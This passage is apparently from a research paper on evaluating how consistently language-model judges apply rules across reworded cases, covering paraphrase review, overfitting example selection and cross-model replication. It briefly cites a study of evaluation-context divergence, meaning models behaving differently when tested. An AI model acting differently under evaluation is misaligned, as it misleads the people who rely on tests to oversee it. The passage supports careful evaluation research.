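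A language model can't be relied on to catch rewrites that change a case's meaning. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of instructions for robots, one researcher read 240 rewordings that a model had accepted as equivalent and judged that 78 of them, or 32 percent, changed the robot's task. The researcher knew the study's hypotheses, so the share may be off, but it is too large to ignore. At least three people who don't know how the test model responded should check each rewrite. The tester can then repeat the analysis on the rewrites that all the reviewers rated fully equivalent. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, only 7 of the 20 items met the strictest standard, but the main differences grew larger.

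Tuning the examples on the test cases would also make the results look better than they are. Suppose a tester tries 20 example sets that have no effect, each on its own 490 families, and reports only the best one. By chance, that set will appear to cut flips by more than 2.5 points. Operators should choose among examples on separate families and use the test families only once. He and colleagues followed this pattern when they revised rules, with 20 conversations per rule for training, 20 for choosing among revisions and 5,000 others for the final test. Writing down the example pool, the prompts and the main comparison before the first run removes much of the temptation to pick a favorable result afterward. Messing cites a re-evaluation in which 31 percent of hypotheses tested with labels from leading models came out wrong under some choices of model and prompt.

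A result from one model under one rule may not hold for other models or rules. The ranking of the judges that Weng and colleagues tested changed with the policy. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5 percent. These figures concern average ratings, not flips, but they suggest that adding another model is more informative than adding another paraphrase. The tester can repeat the experiment with at least three models from different companies and with different kinds of rules, such as one with a numerical limit, one that depends on the writer's intent and one with several exceptions.

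To save money, the tester could repeat only three conditions (the rule alone, the neutral text, and the rule plus examples), which cuts the calls per family from 88 to 40. The tester should report each model and rule separately, because an average would hide a case in which examples make one model more consistent and another less so.
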